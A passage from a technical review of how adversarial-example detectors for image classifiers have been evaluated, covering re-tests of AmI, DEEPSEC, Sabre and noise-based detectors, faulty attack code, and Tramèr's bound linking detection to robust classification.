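Resampling whole batches instead of single images gives a more realistic confidence interval, provided there are more than a few batches, but it cannot correct a biased AUC. Attacked copies of the same photograph are also related, so attacking 1,000 photographs in three ways does not provide 3,000 independent tests. The evaluator should then resample each photograph together with all its copies.

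### The re-examination of AmI

The published record of AmI, a detector for face recognition, shows how much these choices matter. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma et al., 2018) proposed the method, which looks for "witnesses", neurons that respond to the eyes, nose or mouth. A second version of the network strengthens the witnesses and weakens other neurons. AmI flags an image if the two versions label it differently, on the assumption that a correct label depends on visible features and survives the change.

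The strengthening step replaces a witness value v with

v′ = ε·v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ)))·v,

where min and σ are the minimum and standard deviation of the witness values. Here ε is a fixed factor of 1.15 and has nothing to do with a perturbation budget. The parameter β controls how quickly the second term grows. For a value two standard deviations above the minimum, the total multiplier is 1.18 at the default β of 60 and 1.48 at a β of 5. A smaller β therefore changes the network more, which can make it disagree with the original more often on clean and adversarial images alike. Since AmI gives only a yes-or-no verdict, β plays much the same role as a threshold, and each value gives one point on a ROC plot.

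Tao and colleagues tested 100 adversarial examples for each attack and reported an average detection rate of 94%. They say they set β to 60 using 100 benign images outside the test set.

In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) reported a detection rate of 0%. He picked a wrong label at random, attacked the original network, and checked whether the attack fooled both versions of the network in the same way. If it did not, he tried again with another label. The median number of attempts was 25, and only the final image counted.

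The two results are compatible. If each attempt had the same chance of getting through, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would have flagged about 97% of individual attempts. Tao and colleagues had reported detection rates of 91–100% for attacks of this family. Their figure is the share of adversarial images that AmI flags, while Carlini's describes an attacker who can keep trying and test each image on a copy of the detector. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) objected in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* that Carlini's evaluation considered only false negatives. That is appropriate for measuring what such an attacker can achieve, but it doesn't measure how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

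Ma and Ye then published a revised study of AmI. With the released code and the default β, they found much lower detection rates than the original paper. They could match its figures only by choosing a different β for nearly every attack:

| Attack | Reported by Tao and colleagues | Ma and Ye, β = 60 | β that matches the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first label as target | 0.97 | 0.19 | 8 |
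| Patch, next label as target | 0.98 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Glasses, first label as target | 0.85 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Glasses, next label as target | 0.85 | 0.44 | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 0.91 | 0.66 | 12 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.90 | 0.61 | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that the original results came from tuning β. The exact matches are weak evidence for this, because if detection rises steadily as β falls, some value of β will match almost any rate above the default result. The table does show that the reproduction at β = 60 behaved differently from the detector in the original paper.

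Ma and Ye also wrongly criticise the original test set for containing only adversarial examples, which would leave false positives unmeasured. Tao and colleagues reported an FPR of 9.91% on benign images from the main dataset and 8.97% on 1,000 images from another. Ma and Ye give no FPR for the tuned settings in the table above, so readers can't tell how the tuning that raised detection rates affected false positives.

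They do give the necessary counts for a separate test with Carlini and Wagner's attack, at β = 60 and β = 5. The error rates below follow from those counts:

| | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that did not fool the original network | 4,251 | 5,385 |
| Of these, flagged | 10 (0.2%) | 4,948 (92%) |
| Inputs that fooled the original network | 13 | 1,320 |
| Of these, flagged | 10 (77%) | 1,320 (100%) |

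Ma and Ye emphasise that three adversarial examples missed at β = 60 were all caught at β = 5. But the false positive rate at β = 5 is 92%, and a rule that flagged 92% of inputs at random would catch all three 78% of the time. The AUC of a yes-or-no detector is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2 if ties count as half. This gives 0.88 for β = 60 and 0.54 for β = 5, so by this measure β = 5 is barely better than chance, even though it detects every adversarial example.

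At β = 5, the altered network never restored the true label of an image that had fooled the original. It also changed the label of most images that the original had labelled correctly. This looks more like a network that no longer works than one that has learned to rely on facial features.

The "benign" inputs behind these rates are failed attacks, and unmodified photographs might trigger fewer false alarms. The TPR at β = 60 comes from only 13 images, so its 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 95%. The two columns also cannot describe the same inputs, because the number that fooled the original network rose from 13 to 1,320, and β does not affect that network. Ma and Ye generated 6,705 inputs, but the β = 60 column covers only 4,264. If those 4,264 are a subset of the 6,705, at least 3,814 (90%) of the 4,251 failed attacks in that column were flagged at β = 5, so false positives would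 still have risen.

The two papers also seem to have run AmI at different operating points. At β = 60, Tao and colleagues reported an FPR of 9.91%, while the reproduction flagged only 0.2% of failed attacks. Some of the drop in detection may therefore reflect fewer alarms overall. The difference can be large. When Tao and colleagues tested partial versions of AmI on the first patch attack, strengthening alone caught 8% of attacks at an FPR of 2.33%, and weakening alone caught 94% at 7.87%. If the weakening step had less effect in the reproduction, that could explain the low detection rates, but neither paper tests this.

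Ma and Ye also report that AmI's results depend on the operating system and the deep-learning framework. It caught two of three adversarial examples with PyTorch on Windows, two of four with PyTorch on a Mac, and none of four with Caffe on Linux. These samples are too small to establish a difference. The 2023 version labels the Caffe result as coming from Windows, which further weakens the claim about operating systems.

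The listed labels suggest another explanation. For two of the people shown, the original network gave the correct label on Windows and a wrong one on the Mac, both with PyTorch. If the image files were the same, the difference arose before AmI changed any neurons, perhaps in how the code loaded or scaled the images. Comparing the pixel values that reached the network on each machine would settle this, but Ma and Ye report no such comparison.

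## Test attacks that were too weak

A ROC curve describes a detector's performance only on the adversarial examples used in the test. Different examples can give the same detector a very different curve, even if the evaluation has none of the faults described so far. Attackers choose their own attacks, so the detection rate that matters for security is the lowest one any attack within the budget can cause. Testing with particular attacks gives only an upper limit on that rate.

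Suppose a detector catches 99% of the examples from one attack, 96% from a second and none from a third. Its average detection rate is 65%, but an attacker who knows about the third attack will always evade it. An evaluator who tried only the first two would report an average of 97.5%, and the ROC curves would not show the problem.

Some evaluations used weak examples because faulty attack code fooled the classifier less often than it should have. In others, the code was correct, but the attack tried to fool only the classifier, not the detector.

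Faulty attack code makes the defence look better if the evaluator counts how often an attack gets past both the classifier and the detector. Its effect on a ROC curve, like that of a budget that is too small, depends on whether the evaluator keeps the failed attacks.

### PGD without the sign

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences, including Yu and colleagues' detector, which combines a noise check with a count of attack steps. They became suspicious of the detector's published results because the success rate of PGD depended heavily on the loss function. At ε = 0.1, Yu and colleagues' PGD attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and over 32% of the time with a margin loss, which is the difference between two logits. Changing the loss function typically changes the success rate by a few percentage points at most.

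The gap came from how the released code implemented PGD. Standard L∞ PGD takes the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every pixel by the full step size. Yu and colleagues' version used the gradient without taking its sign or otherwise normalising it, so the length of each step depended on the length of the gradient.

A derivation for two classes shows why this hurts one loss more than the other. Let y be the correct class, z the wrong one, and p_y the probability of y. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

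∇L = (1 − p_y) · ∇(f_z − f_y),

where f_z − f_y is the margin loss. The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length, so PGD with the sign would take identical steps for both. Without the sign, the factor 1 − p_y shortens the cross-entropy steps. It is 0.12 if the correct class leads by two logits, but only 0.000006 if it leads by twelve. Other things being equal, the first step on the second image is about 19,000 times shorter, and the attack may run out of steps before the image has visibly changed.

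Real networks show the same pattern. Tramèr and colleagues report that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is often 0.00001 or smaller when the classifier is confident and can reach 1 when it is not. The gradient of the margin loss tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

Whether the missing sign was a mistake is open to argument. The original paper does not define PGD, and its authors told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left the sign out deliberately. But a reader seeing the name "PGD" would probably have assumed it meant the standard attack.

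The detector also used this version of PGD to count how many steps an input needs to change its label. The count is meant to indicate the distance to the decision boundary, but without taking the sign of the gradient, it also depends on the gradient's length. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD, though they did not test this. Omitting the sign may therefore have weakened both the attack and the defence.

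Yu and colleagues had also tried an adaptive attack that summed four loss terms: one for fooling the classifier and three for passing the detector's checks. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term dominated, so that the attack did little to avoid detection. They replaced this attack with a simpler search for images that pass both the noise check and the step count. The new attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

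The new result does not contradict the 97.6% detection rate reported earlier for ImageNet, because that rate applied to an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. The re-test changed both the PGD steps and the goal of the attack, so it does not show how much the missing sign contributed.

A coding error also hid the weakness of Sabre, a defence that *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines.

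### The DEEPSEC benchmark

An error in a shared benchmark can affect many comparisons at once. In 2019, Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC, a platform with its own versions of common attacks and defences, including three detectors. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, compared its attack success rates with those of other implementations:

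| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66%, re-implemented on the same network |
| JSMA, which changes a limited share of the pixels | 76% | 95%, with the CleverHans version |
| Iterated FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100%, in earlier work |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100%, in earlier work |

The FGSM comparison is the strongest because it uses the same network. Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The re-implementation's 66% is almost five standard deviations above that mean, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The last two comparisons are weaker because the earlier work may have attacked different networks.

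In an unfinished draft of the same critique, Carlini describes loading DEEPSEC's trained network into CleverHans and attacking it there with FGSM, which succeeded on 61% of images. The original DEEPSEC network also mislabelled 61% of the resulting images. The difference therefore came from the attack code, not from an error in copying the network. He could not identify the fault in that code.

The draft also criticises how DEEPSEC compared detectors. Ling and colleagues adjusted each detector's settings separately for each attack, which no operator could do in advance. They aimed for similar false-positive rates across detectors, but the rates ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%. Under the normal model used earlier, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 would catch 36% of attacks at the lower rate and 68% at the higher one. A difference that large between two detectors could therefore come entirely from their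 thresholds.

DEEPSEC's figures also imply that MNIST adversarial examples with a budget of 0.2 were harder to detect than those with a budget of 0.5. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can also change it by only 0.2, so a larger budget cannot make detection easier. Carlini attributes the pattern to FGSM, which takes only one step. Even a correct implementation of FGSM can give a poor estimate of what an attacker could do with a large budget.

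DEEPSEC also tested defended networks only on examples that had fooled an undefended one, which made some attacks hard to compare. LLC, an attack that aims for the least likely label, fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network on 134 of 1,000 images. ILLC, its iterated version, fooled it on all 1,000. Against an adversarially trained network, LLC then succeeded on 39% of its 134 examples (about 52) and ILLC on 16.3% of its 1,000 (163), so the weaker attack looked stronger. DEEPSEC did not report whether the other 866 LLC images fooled the defended network.

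Re-tests can have the opposite problem, an attack that exceeds its allowed budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that an attack published in 2024 had changed pixels by up to 160/255, which is 63% of the full range and 20 times the intended L∞ budget of 8/255. When the attack stayed within that budget, the defence, a classifier rather than a detector, kept some of its robustness. A low robustness figure from a re-test therefore needs as much checking as a high one from the original paper.

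### Attacks that ignore the detector

Correct attack code can still produce examples that are too easy to detect. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector is present and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and its training method but cannot access the trained detector, so it practises on a substitute.

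The zero-knowledge attack is the easiest for a detector to handle, and a detector that fails against it will also fail against the others. Even against this attack, six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined were significantly less effective than believed. The original papers had often tested the detectors on older attacks, and the detectors missed examples from a stronger attack even though it wasn't designed to evade them.

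Other detectors did well against the zero-knowledge attack and failed only when the attacker took them into account. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained the "outlier" class detector of Grosse and colleagues on examples from their own attack. It flagged 98.5% of new examples made with the same attack, and a similar detector from Gong and colleagues flagged 98%. When the attack targeted the detector as well as the classifier, it succeeded every time against both detectors.

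Evading the detectors required only slightly larger changes to the images. The average adversarial change to an MNIST digit had an L2 length of 2.05 without a detector, 2.26 when it had to get past Grosse and colleagues' detector, and 2.31 when it had to get past Gong and colleagues'. An ROC curve from the first experiment would have looked excellent and been correct for that attack, but it would have been useless for predicting the second result.

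Of the ten detectors, five gave no extra protection against an attacker with perfect knowledge, and three gave only a little. The other two helped only on simple datasets.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the obvious way to include a detector in an attack often makes the detector look much more robust than it is. When a single adaptive attack fails, the reason may therefore be that the attack was weak rather than that the detector is robust.

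### Two re-tests of a noise-based detector

Roth and colleagues concluded that their test, which measures how logits change under noise, "can predict with high accuracy if the sample is natural or adversarial". Tramèr and colleagues showed why the attacks in the original paper were easy for it to catch. For an image with label y and another class z, they rewrote the detector's statistic before standardisation as the average over noise of

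g = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] + [f_y(x) − f_z(x)].

The first bracket is large if noise moves the image towards class z. The second is large if label y has a big lead without noise. To avoid detection, an attack has to keep their sum near its usual value for clean images.

Standard attacks tend to make one of the two brackets too large. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, so its examples lie close to the decision boundary and noise easily moves them back across it. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which gives the wrong label an unusually large lead. Roth and colleagues' own adaptive attack averages the PGD loss over noisy copies of the input, which reduces the first bracket but not the second.

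The following invented logits extend the earlier example of a cat that the classifier labels "dog", in which clean images of dogs had an average g of 0.4:

| Adversarial image | Dog and cat logits | Average under noise | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just across the boundary | 7.2 and 7.0 | 6.5 and 7.6 | 1.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 |
| Very confident | 30 and 5 | 22 and 9 | −13 + 25 = 12 |
| Very confident, less affected by noise | 30 and 5 | 27 and 6 | −21 + 25 = 4 |
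| Similar to a clean image of a dog | 9.0 and 7.0 | 8.7 and 7.1 | −1.6 + 2.0 = 0.4 |

The detector can easily flag the first three images, but the fourth has the same g as an average clean image, so no threshold on g separates such images from clean ones.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the released code on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They give the originally claimed detection rate for this budget as 71.4%, which is much lower than the 99.1% for ordinary PGD mentioned earlier and probably refers to the attack that averages over noise. They first made adversarial examples whose logits resembled those of clean images. The detector caught 17% of these with one source of noise and 10% with ten. More sources make false alarms more likely, so the detector must apply each check less strictly to keep the same FPR.

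Making the examples stable under noise as well reduced the detection rate to 0%. This was below the false positive rate, so the detector was more likely to flag a clean image than an adversarial one.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, reached a similar result independently. They used a different network, a 56-layer ResNet, and tested the detector on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with pixels scaled to [−1,1]. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 5%:

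| Standard deviation of the noise | Standard attack | Attack averaged over noise | Attack that imitates clean logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

Guessing at random would give a TPR of 5%, so the detector did worse than chance against the last attack at every noise level. An evaluator who stopped at the weak adaptive attack in the middle column could have reported that the detector still caught 88% of attacks designed with knowledge of it. The chosen FPR matters too. At a noise level of 0.1, the attack averaged over noise left a TPR of 48.8% at 5% FPR, but only 3.6% at 1% FPR.

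The bottom row also suggests that the detector was not always measuring stability under noise. Hosseini and colleagues clipped the noisy copies to [−1,1]. When the noise has a standard deviation of 10, this sets about 92% of pixel values to −1 or 1, whatever the original image. The network's output for these copies can hardly depend on the image, so differences in g must come mostly from the second bracket, which measures confidence. The standard attack in this experiment aimed for a lead of 50 logits. Its examples were probably easy to detect because the network classified them with such high confidence, and checking the original logits without any noise might have caught them as well.

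Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the detector. They trained a small neural network to recognise adversarial examples from the logits of clean and noisy copies, including examples that imitated clean logits. At 5% FPR, it caught 62.7% of these imitating examples, but only 1.7% once the attack targeted the new network. After repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the TPR was still only 2.9%. They conclude that logits are not a reliable way to detect adversarial examples, although they tested only one dataset and one classifier.

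### When the adaptive attack is too weak

By 2020, most researchers had accepted that a defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They got past all thirteen defences they examined, even though almost all of them had been tested with adaptive attacks. Some of the original attacks were methods that had worked against an earlier defence and had not been changed to suit the new one.

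Their re-test of asymmetrical adversarial training, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2020, had a less one-sided result. The method uses attacked images to train one detector for each class to recognise genuine members of that class. In the "integrated" version, an ordinary classifier chooses a label, and the image is rejected if the detector for that label gives it too low a score. The "generative" version has no separate classifier. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

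Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to survive because its evaluation seemed careful, but the original adaptive attack had a weak objective. Against the generative version, the attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. It could do this by raising the scores of all classes equally, which would leave the label unchanged. Against the integrated version, it could use part of its budget on detectors that did not affect the decision.

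An attack that targeted the relevant detector reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 30% to 11% for the integrated version and from 55% to 37% for the generative one, both at an FPR of 5%. The defence was therefore weaker than first reported, but still partly effective. Doubling the number of PGD steps and adding ten random restarts lowered the result by only one more percentage point, and Tramèr and colleagues thought a much stronger attack unlikely. However, 37% was still below the figure they cite for ordinary adversarial training, which needs no detector.

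### Claims about known attacks

Researchers can legitimately claim only that a detector recognises certain known attacks. Such a detector could be useful against people who run public attack tools without knowing what protects the system. The disagreement over DEEPSEC was partly about how clearly a paper must state this limit.

In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), an issue on DEEPSEC's code page, Carlini objected that the benchmark made its adversarial examples on an undefended network and then reused them against every defence. The code's owner replied that the paper had stated this limit and assumed an attacker who knows the classifier but is unaware of any defence. He added that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best.

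Carlini answered that the abstract, introduction and conclusion should state the limit too. For example, DEEPSEC had concluded that all its detectors separated clean images from "existing attacks" about equally well, and he wanted that claim restricted to attacks transferred from an undefended network. He also reported that a conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against attackers with full knowledge.

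An adaptive test cannot prove a detector secure, as the reply says, and Tramèr and colleagues accept the same limit for their own results on asymmetrical adversarial training. But a test without adaptive attacks gives even less information about an attacker who knows the detector. The narrower claim, that a detector works against attackers who don't know about it, also depends on testing with strong, correctly implemented attacks, as the six detectors that failed Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge test show.

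A defence may stop a known attack by relying on a trivial cue. Tramèr and colleagues suggest, as an informal rule, that for any attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The detection rule described earlier, which looks for fractional pixel values, is an example.

Detectors are also harder to re-test than ordinary classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues found that AutoAttack, an automated set of strong attacks, could not run directly against many of the defences they studied, including detectors, so someone has to design an attack for each new detector by hand. Until then, PGD results such as those *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reported in 2026 show how well the method detects PGD, but not how well it would perform against an attacker who also targets its score.

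## Signs of error in the published numbers

A weak or faulty attack often leaves signs in a paper's tables and graphs that a reader can find without the code. For example, Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of Yu and colleagues' detector because of a large gap between two loss functions.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a checklist of these signs in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It replaced a shorter list in Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). Carlini had posted that list after he and his co-authors found that over half of the defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, claimed much better results than their defences delivered. The 2019 paper warns against applying the checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest known defences fail a few.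 Most of the items concern classifiers, so some need adjusting before they apply to a detector.

### Results that no defence could achieve

If pixels range from 0 to 1, every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can therefore turn every image into the same solid grey picture. The classifier can only give these pictures the same label or a random one, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is about 10%. If a paper reports higher accuracy at this budget, its attack was too weak, whatever the defence.

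*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes an even clearer case, from a paper accepted at the same security conference a year earlier. That paper's graph showed attacks succeeding only about 30% of the time with a budget of 2.5, although pixels ranged from 0 to 1 and a budget of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other. The budget may have been in normalised units. With the usual MNIST standard deviation of 0.3081, it would then be 0.77 on the original scale, which is still enough to turn every image grey.

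A detector can legitimately do well at a budget of 0.5, because it can flag every grey picture. The equivalent limit for a detector is 1.0, because at that budget the attacker can replace an image with an unaltered photograph from another class. The detector is no more likely to flag this photograph than any other clean image, so its TPR cannot exceed its FPR by more than chance.

The same swap limits the TPR a detector can reach in the L2 norm. Carlini and colleagues report that the median distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. At a budget of 9, an attacker could therefore swap at least half the digits for real images of other digits. A detector with an FPR of 20% would catch only about 20% of these, so its overall TPR could not be much above 60% even if it caught every other attack.

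### Attacks that do worse than they should

Comparing two attacks can also reveal signs of error when one attacker could always copy the other. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack should never be higher than accuracy on unmodified images. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy should not rise with the budget. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't.

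When a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one, the usual reason is gradient masking, in which the defence makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying random noise of the permitted size and doubling the number of attack steps. If either finds many new adversarial examples, the main attack was too weak.

Accuracy can rise slightly under a stronger attack by chance. With 1,000 images and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a rise of half a point is only weak evidence of an error.

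If a detector's results improve as the attack's budget grows, the attack may have used its whole budget and ignored the detector, as in the L1 results described earlier. This is a more ordinary explanation than a coding error.

A reader can also compare a paper's baselines with results published elsewhere. If a well-studied defence performs much worse in the new paper, its implementation there may be faulty, which makes the proposed method look better. The opposite error is to quote a result that later work has overturned. If a paper first reported 99% accuracy for a defence and a stronger attack then reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say that later papers should report 80%.

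### The Sabre case

Sabre, which Diallo and Patras presented at IEEE S&P 2024, showed nearly all of these signs. It is a preprocessing defence rather than a detector, and it filters each input to remove adversarial noise before passing the result to a network trained on attacked examples. Diallo and Patras claimed that it reduced the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%.

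Carlini lists the signs in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* and prints the reply that Sabre's authors gave to an advance copy of his criticisms:

| Sign | Published result | Authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above chance at a budget of 0.5 | About 92.66% on MNIST | The limit is sound in theory, but an attack may not find the necessary perturbation |
| Higher accuracy under attack | On speech commands, 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20-step PGD | Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, and clean inputs also contain noise |
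| Many steps worse than one | Higher accuracy under 100-step PGD than under FGSM | Standard iterative attacks also perturb inputs that the network already mislabels |
| Baseline below its known value | 30% for adversarial training on MNIST at 0.3, compared with roughly 90% elsewhere | They trained this baseline with 7-step PGD instead of 40-step PGD |

The 92.66% figure is an estimate from a graph. Carlini's blog post gives the accuracy at that budget as over 60%, which is also far above the possible 10%.

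The first explanation supports the main point, because if the attack misses a valid perturbation, the graph shows how well the attack works rather than how robust the defence is. Carlini's reply to the second explanation is that, if it were true, an attack that returned its input unchanged would be stronger than the attacks in the paper.

The third explanation is possible because perturbing an input that the network already mislabels can accidentally correct the label. If an evaluator counts an attack as successful whenever the network mislabels the original input or the result of any step, accuracy can't rise as the attack continues. If the fourth explanation is correct, the paper compared Sabre with a weaker form of adversarial training than most readers would have in mind.

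Carlini traced the results to one line of the evaluation code, which used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique for attacking defences that have no usable gradient. BPDA runs the preprocessing as normal but computes the gradient as if the preprocessing left the input unchanged. Sabre's preprocessing already had a usable gradient, so BPDA replaced it with a much worse one. Sabre's authors say they used BPDA to ensure differentiability regardless of implementation details.

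Removing BPDA reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 5% at a budget of 0.3, and to 0% once Carlini raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy also fell to 0%. According to Carlini, the authors accepted this result and then released three further versions of the code:

| Version | Relevant change | Carlini's attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Rounds pixel values, using a function whose gradient mostly points the wrong way | Applies BPDA to the rounding | 21% attack success on MNIST; 100% on CIFAR-10, with a network he trained himself |
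| Third | Rounds inputs to eight levels, so the gradient is zero | Leaves out the rounding while computing the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the authors' network |
| Fourth | Removes all rounding | Reverses the direction of each PGD step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

The second version of Sabre kept most of its accuracy on MNIST, where it rounded every pixel to black or white. But other researchers had reported in 2017 that this kind of rounding limited attacks to a 13% success rate by itself, so Sabre did worse than its rounding step would have done alone. When Carlini rounded to one decimal place instead, his attack succeeded every time.

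Carlini also reports that the authors gave him conflicting accounts of the code. They first told him that rounding was a necessary part of Sabre and had been left out of the first release by accident, but later said that the version without rounding matched the original experiments. When he ran that last version unmodified, PGD raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%, whereas the paper had reported 93%. The authors' printed reply addresses his criticisms of the paper and the first release, but not the later versions.

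The first two signs were obvious enough for GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to identify. Carlini gave it the checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and asked for one thing that suggested a flawed evaluation. It identified the accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and the higher accuracy under attack, and Carlini confirmed both answers. The authors objected that such models often make factual errors and that the input can bias their answers. The second objection is partly valid, because Carlini's prompts directed the model to a particular paragraph or figure. The test shows that GPT-4 could apply the checklist to a suspicious result, but not that it could have found the result by itself.

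### What a detection claim implies about classification

Few detector papers contain a result as plainly impossible as Sabre's. Less obvious claims can be checked using a proof by Tramèr (2021) in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He shows that a detector robust at distance ε could be used to build a classifier robust at ε/2, though the classifier might be far too slow to run. Researchers know much more about what robust classifiers can achieve, so they can judge a detection claim by whether the classifier it implies is plausible.

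The proof treats the detector and its classifier as one system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The new classifier receives an image x′ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x, and works as follows:

1. If the system accepts x′, return its label.
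2. If the system rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always succeeds because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The system is robust at that distance, so it correctly labels any such image that it accepts. The new classifier is therefore right whenever the original system is robust on x. It is slow because step 2 may have to search an enormous number of images.

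This is why the limit derived above for detectors is twice the limit for classifiers. No classifier can beat chance at an L∞ budget of 0.5, so no detector can be robust at a budget of 1.0.

To apply the theorem to a published result, Tramèr adds up the ways in which the system can fail. Its robust accuracy is at least

1 − (FPR + FNR + classification error),

where FNR is the false-negative rate, or 1 − TPR, at the same threshold. For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that their CIFAR-10 detector missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks at an FPR of at most 20%, with an L2 budget of 4. The classifier's error was 5%, so the claim implies a robust accuracy of at least 1 − (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.05) = 56%. By the theorem, a classifier with that accuracy must exist at a budget of 2, where the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

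He applied this calculation to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier better than the best then known. The exceptions were Roth and colleagues' detector and one by Jha and colleagues. The table shows some of the results:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
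| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

The count of 12 includes narrow cases such as Yu and colleagues' detector, which exceeds the comparison by only two percentage points. But the formula can count an image twice, for example when the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it, so the true implied accuracies may be higher. A detector can also pass the test and still be vulnerable. Roth and colleagues' detector passed, but the subsequent attacks described above reduced its detection rate to zero.

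An implied breakthrough is implausible but not impossible, because the implied classifier may use unlimited computing time. Tramèr argues that the extra time probably would not help much. Current robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. The implied classifier also uses its extra computation only when labelling an image, not during training. He acknowledges that nobody knows for certain whether slow classifiers could be much more robust.

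Results from defences with mathematically proven robustness give the factor of two some support. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. A certified classifier had similar accuracy at half those budgets, with 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255.

An implausible result also does not show what caused it. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of performance against the strongest possible attack. He sees the lack of adaptive attacks as a main reason for the implausible figures. A paper that claims only to detect certain known attacks does not imply that such a classifier exists, although Carlini and colleagues regard that claim as a bare minimum. The LID detector's high figure could be due to weak attacks, clean originals in the reference set, or both.

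The proof also requires a distance measure for which the direct distance between two images is never longer than a route through a third. Patch size, usually measured as the number of adjacent pixels covered, does not have this property, so the test does not apply to the patch attacks on AmI.

### Inflated results that look normal

A leak in the detector's scores can occur without any of these signs. Suppose an evaluation attacks the classifier correctly in evaluation mode but scores pure batches in training mode. The attack results would look normal, because the leak affects only the detector. More steps and larger budgets would fool the classifier more often, and the baselines could match their known values. Clean accuracy measured in evaluation mode might also look normal.

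In the earlier batch example, Tramèr's test would catch only the larger leaks. He notes that an AUC alone gives no useful bound on robust accuracy, so the calculation again assumes normal scores with equal variance, as well as a classification error of 5%. It uses the threshold at which FPR and FNR are equal, which minimises their sum. It then compares the implied robust accuracy with the 79% that the best classifier reached on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, half the usual budget.

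| Images in a pure batch | AUC | FPR + FNR | Implied accuracy | Above 79%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no leak) | 0.556 | 92% | 3% | No |
| 128 | 0.945 | 26% | 69% | No |
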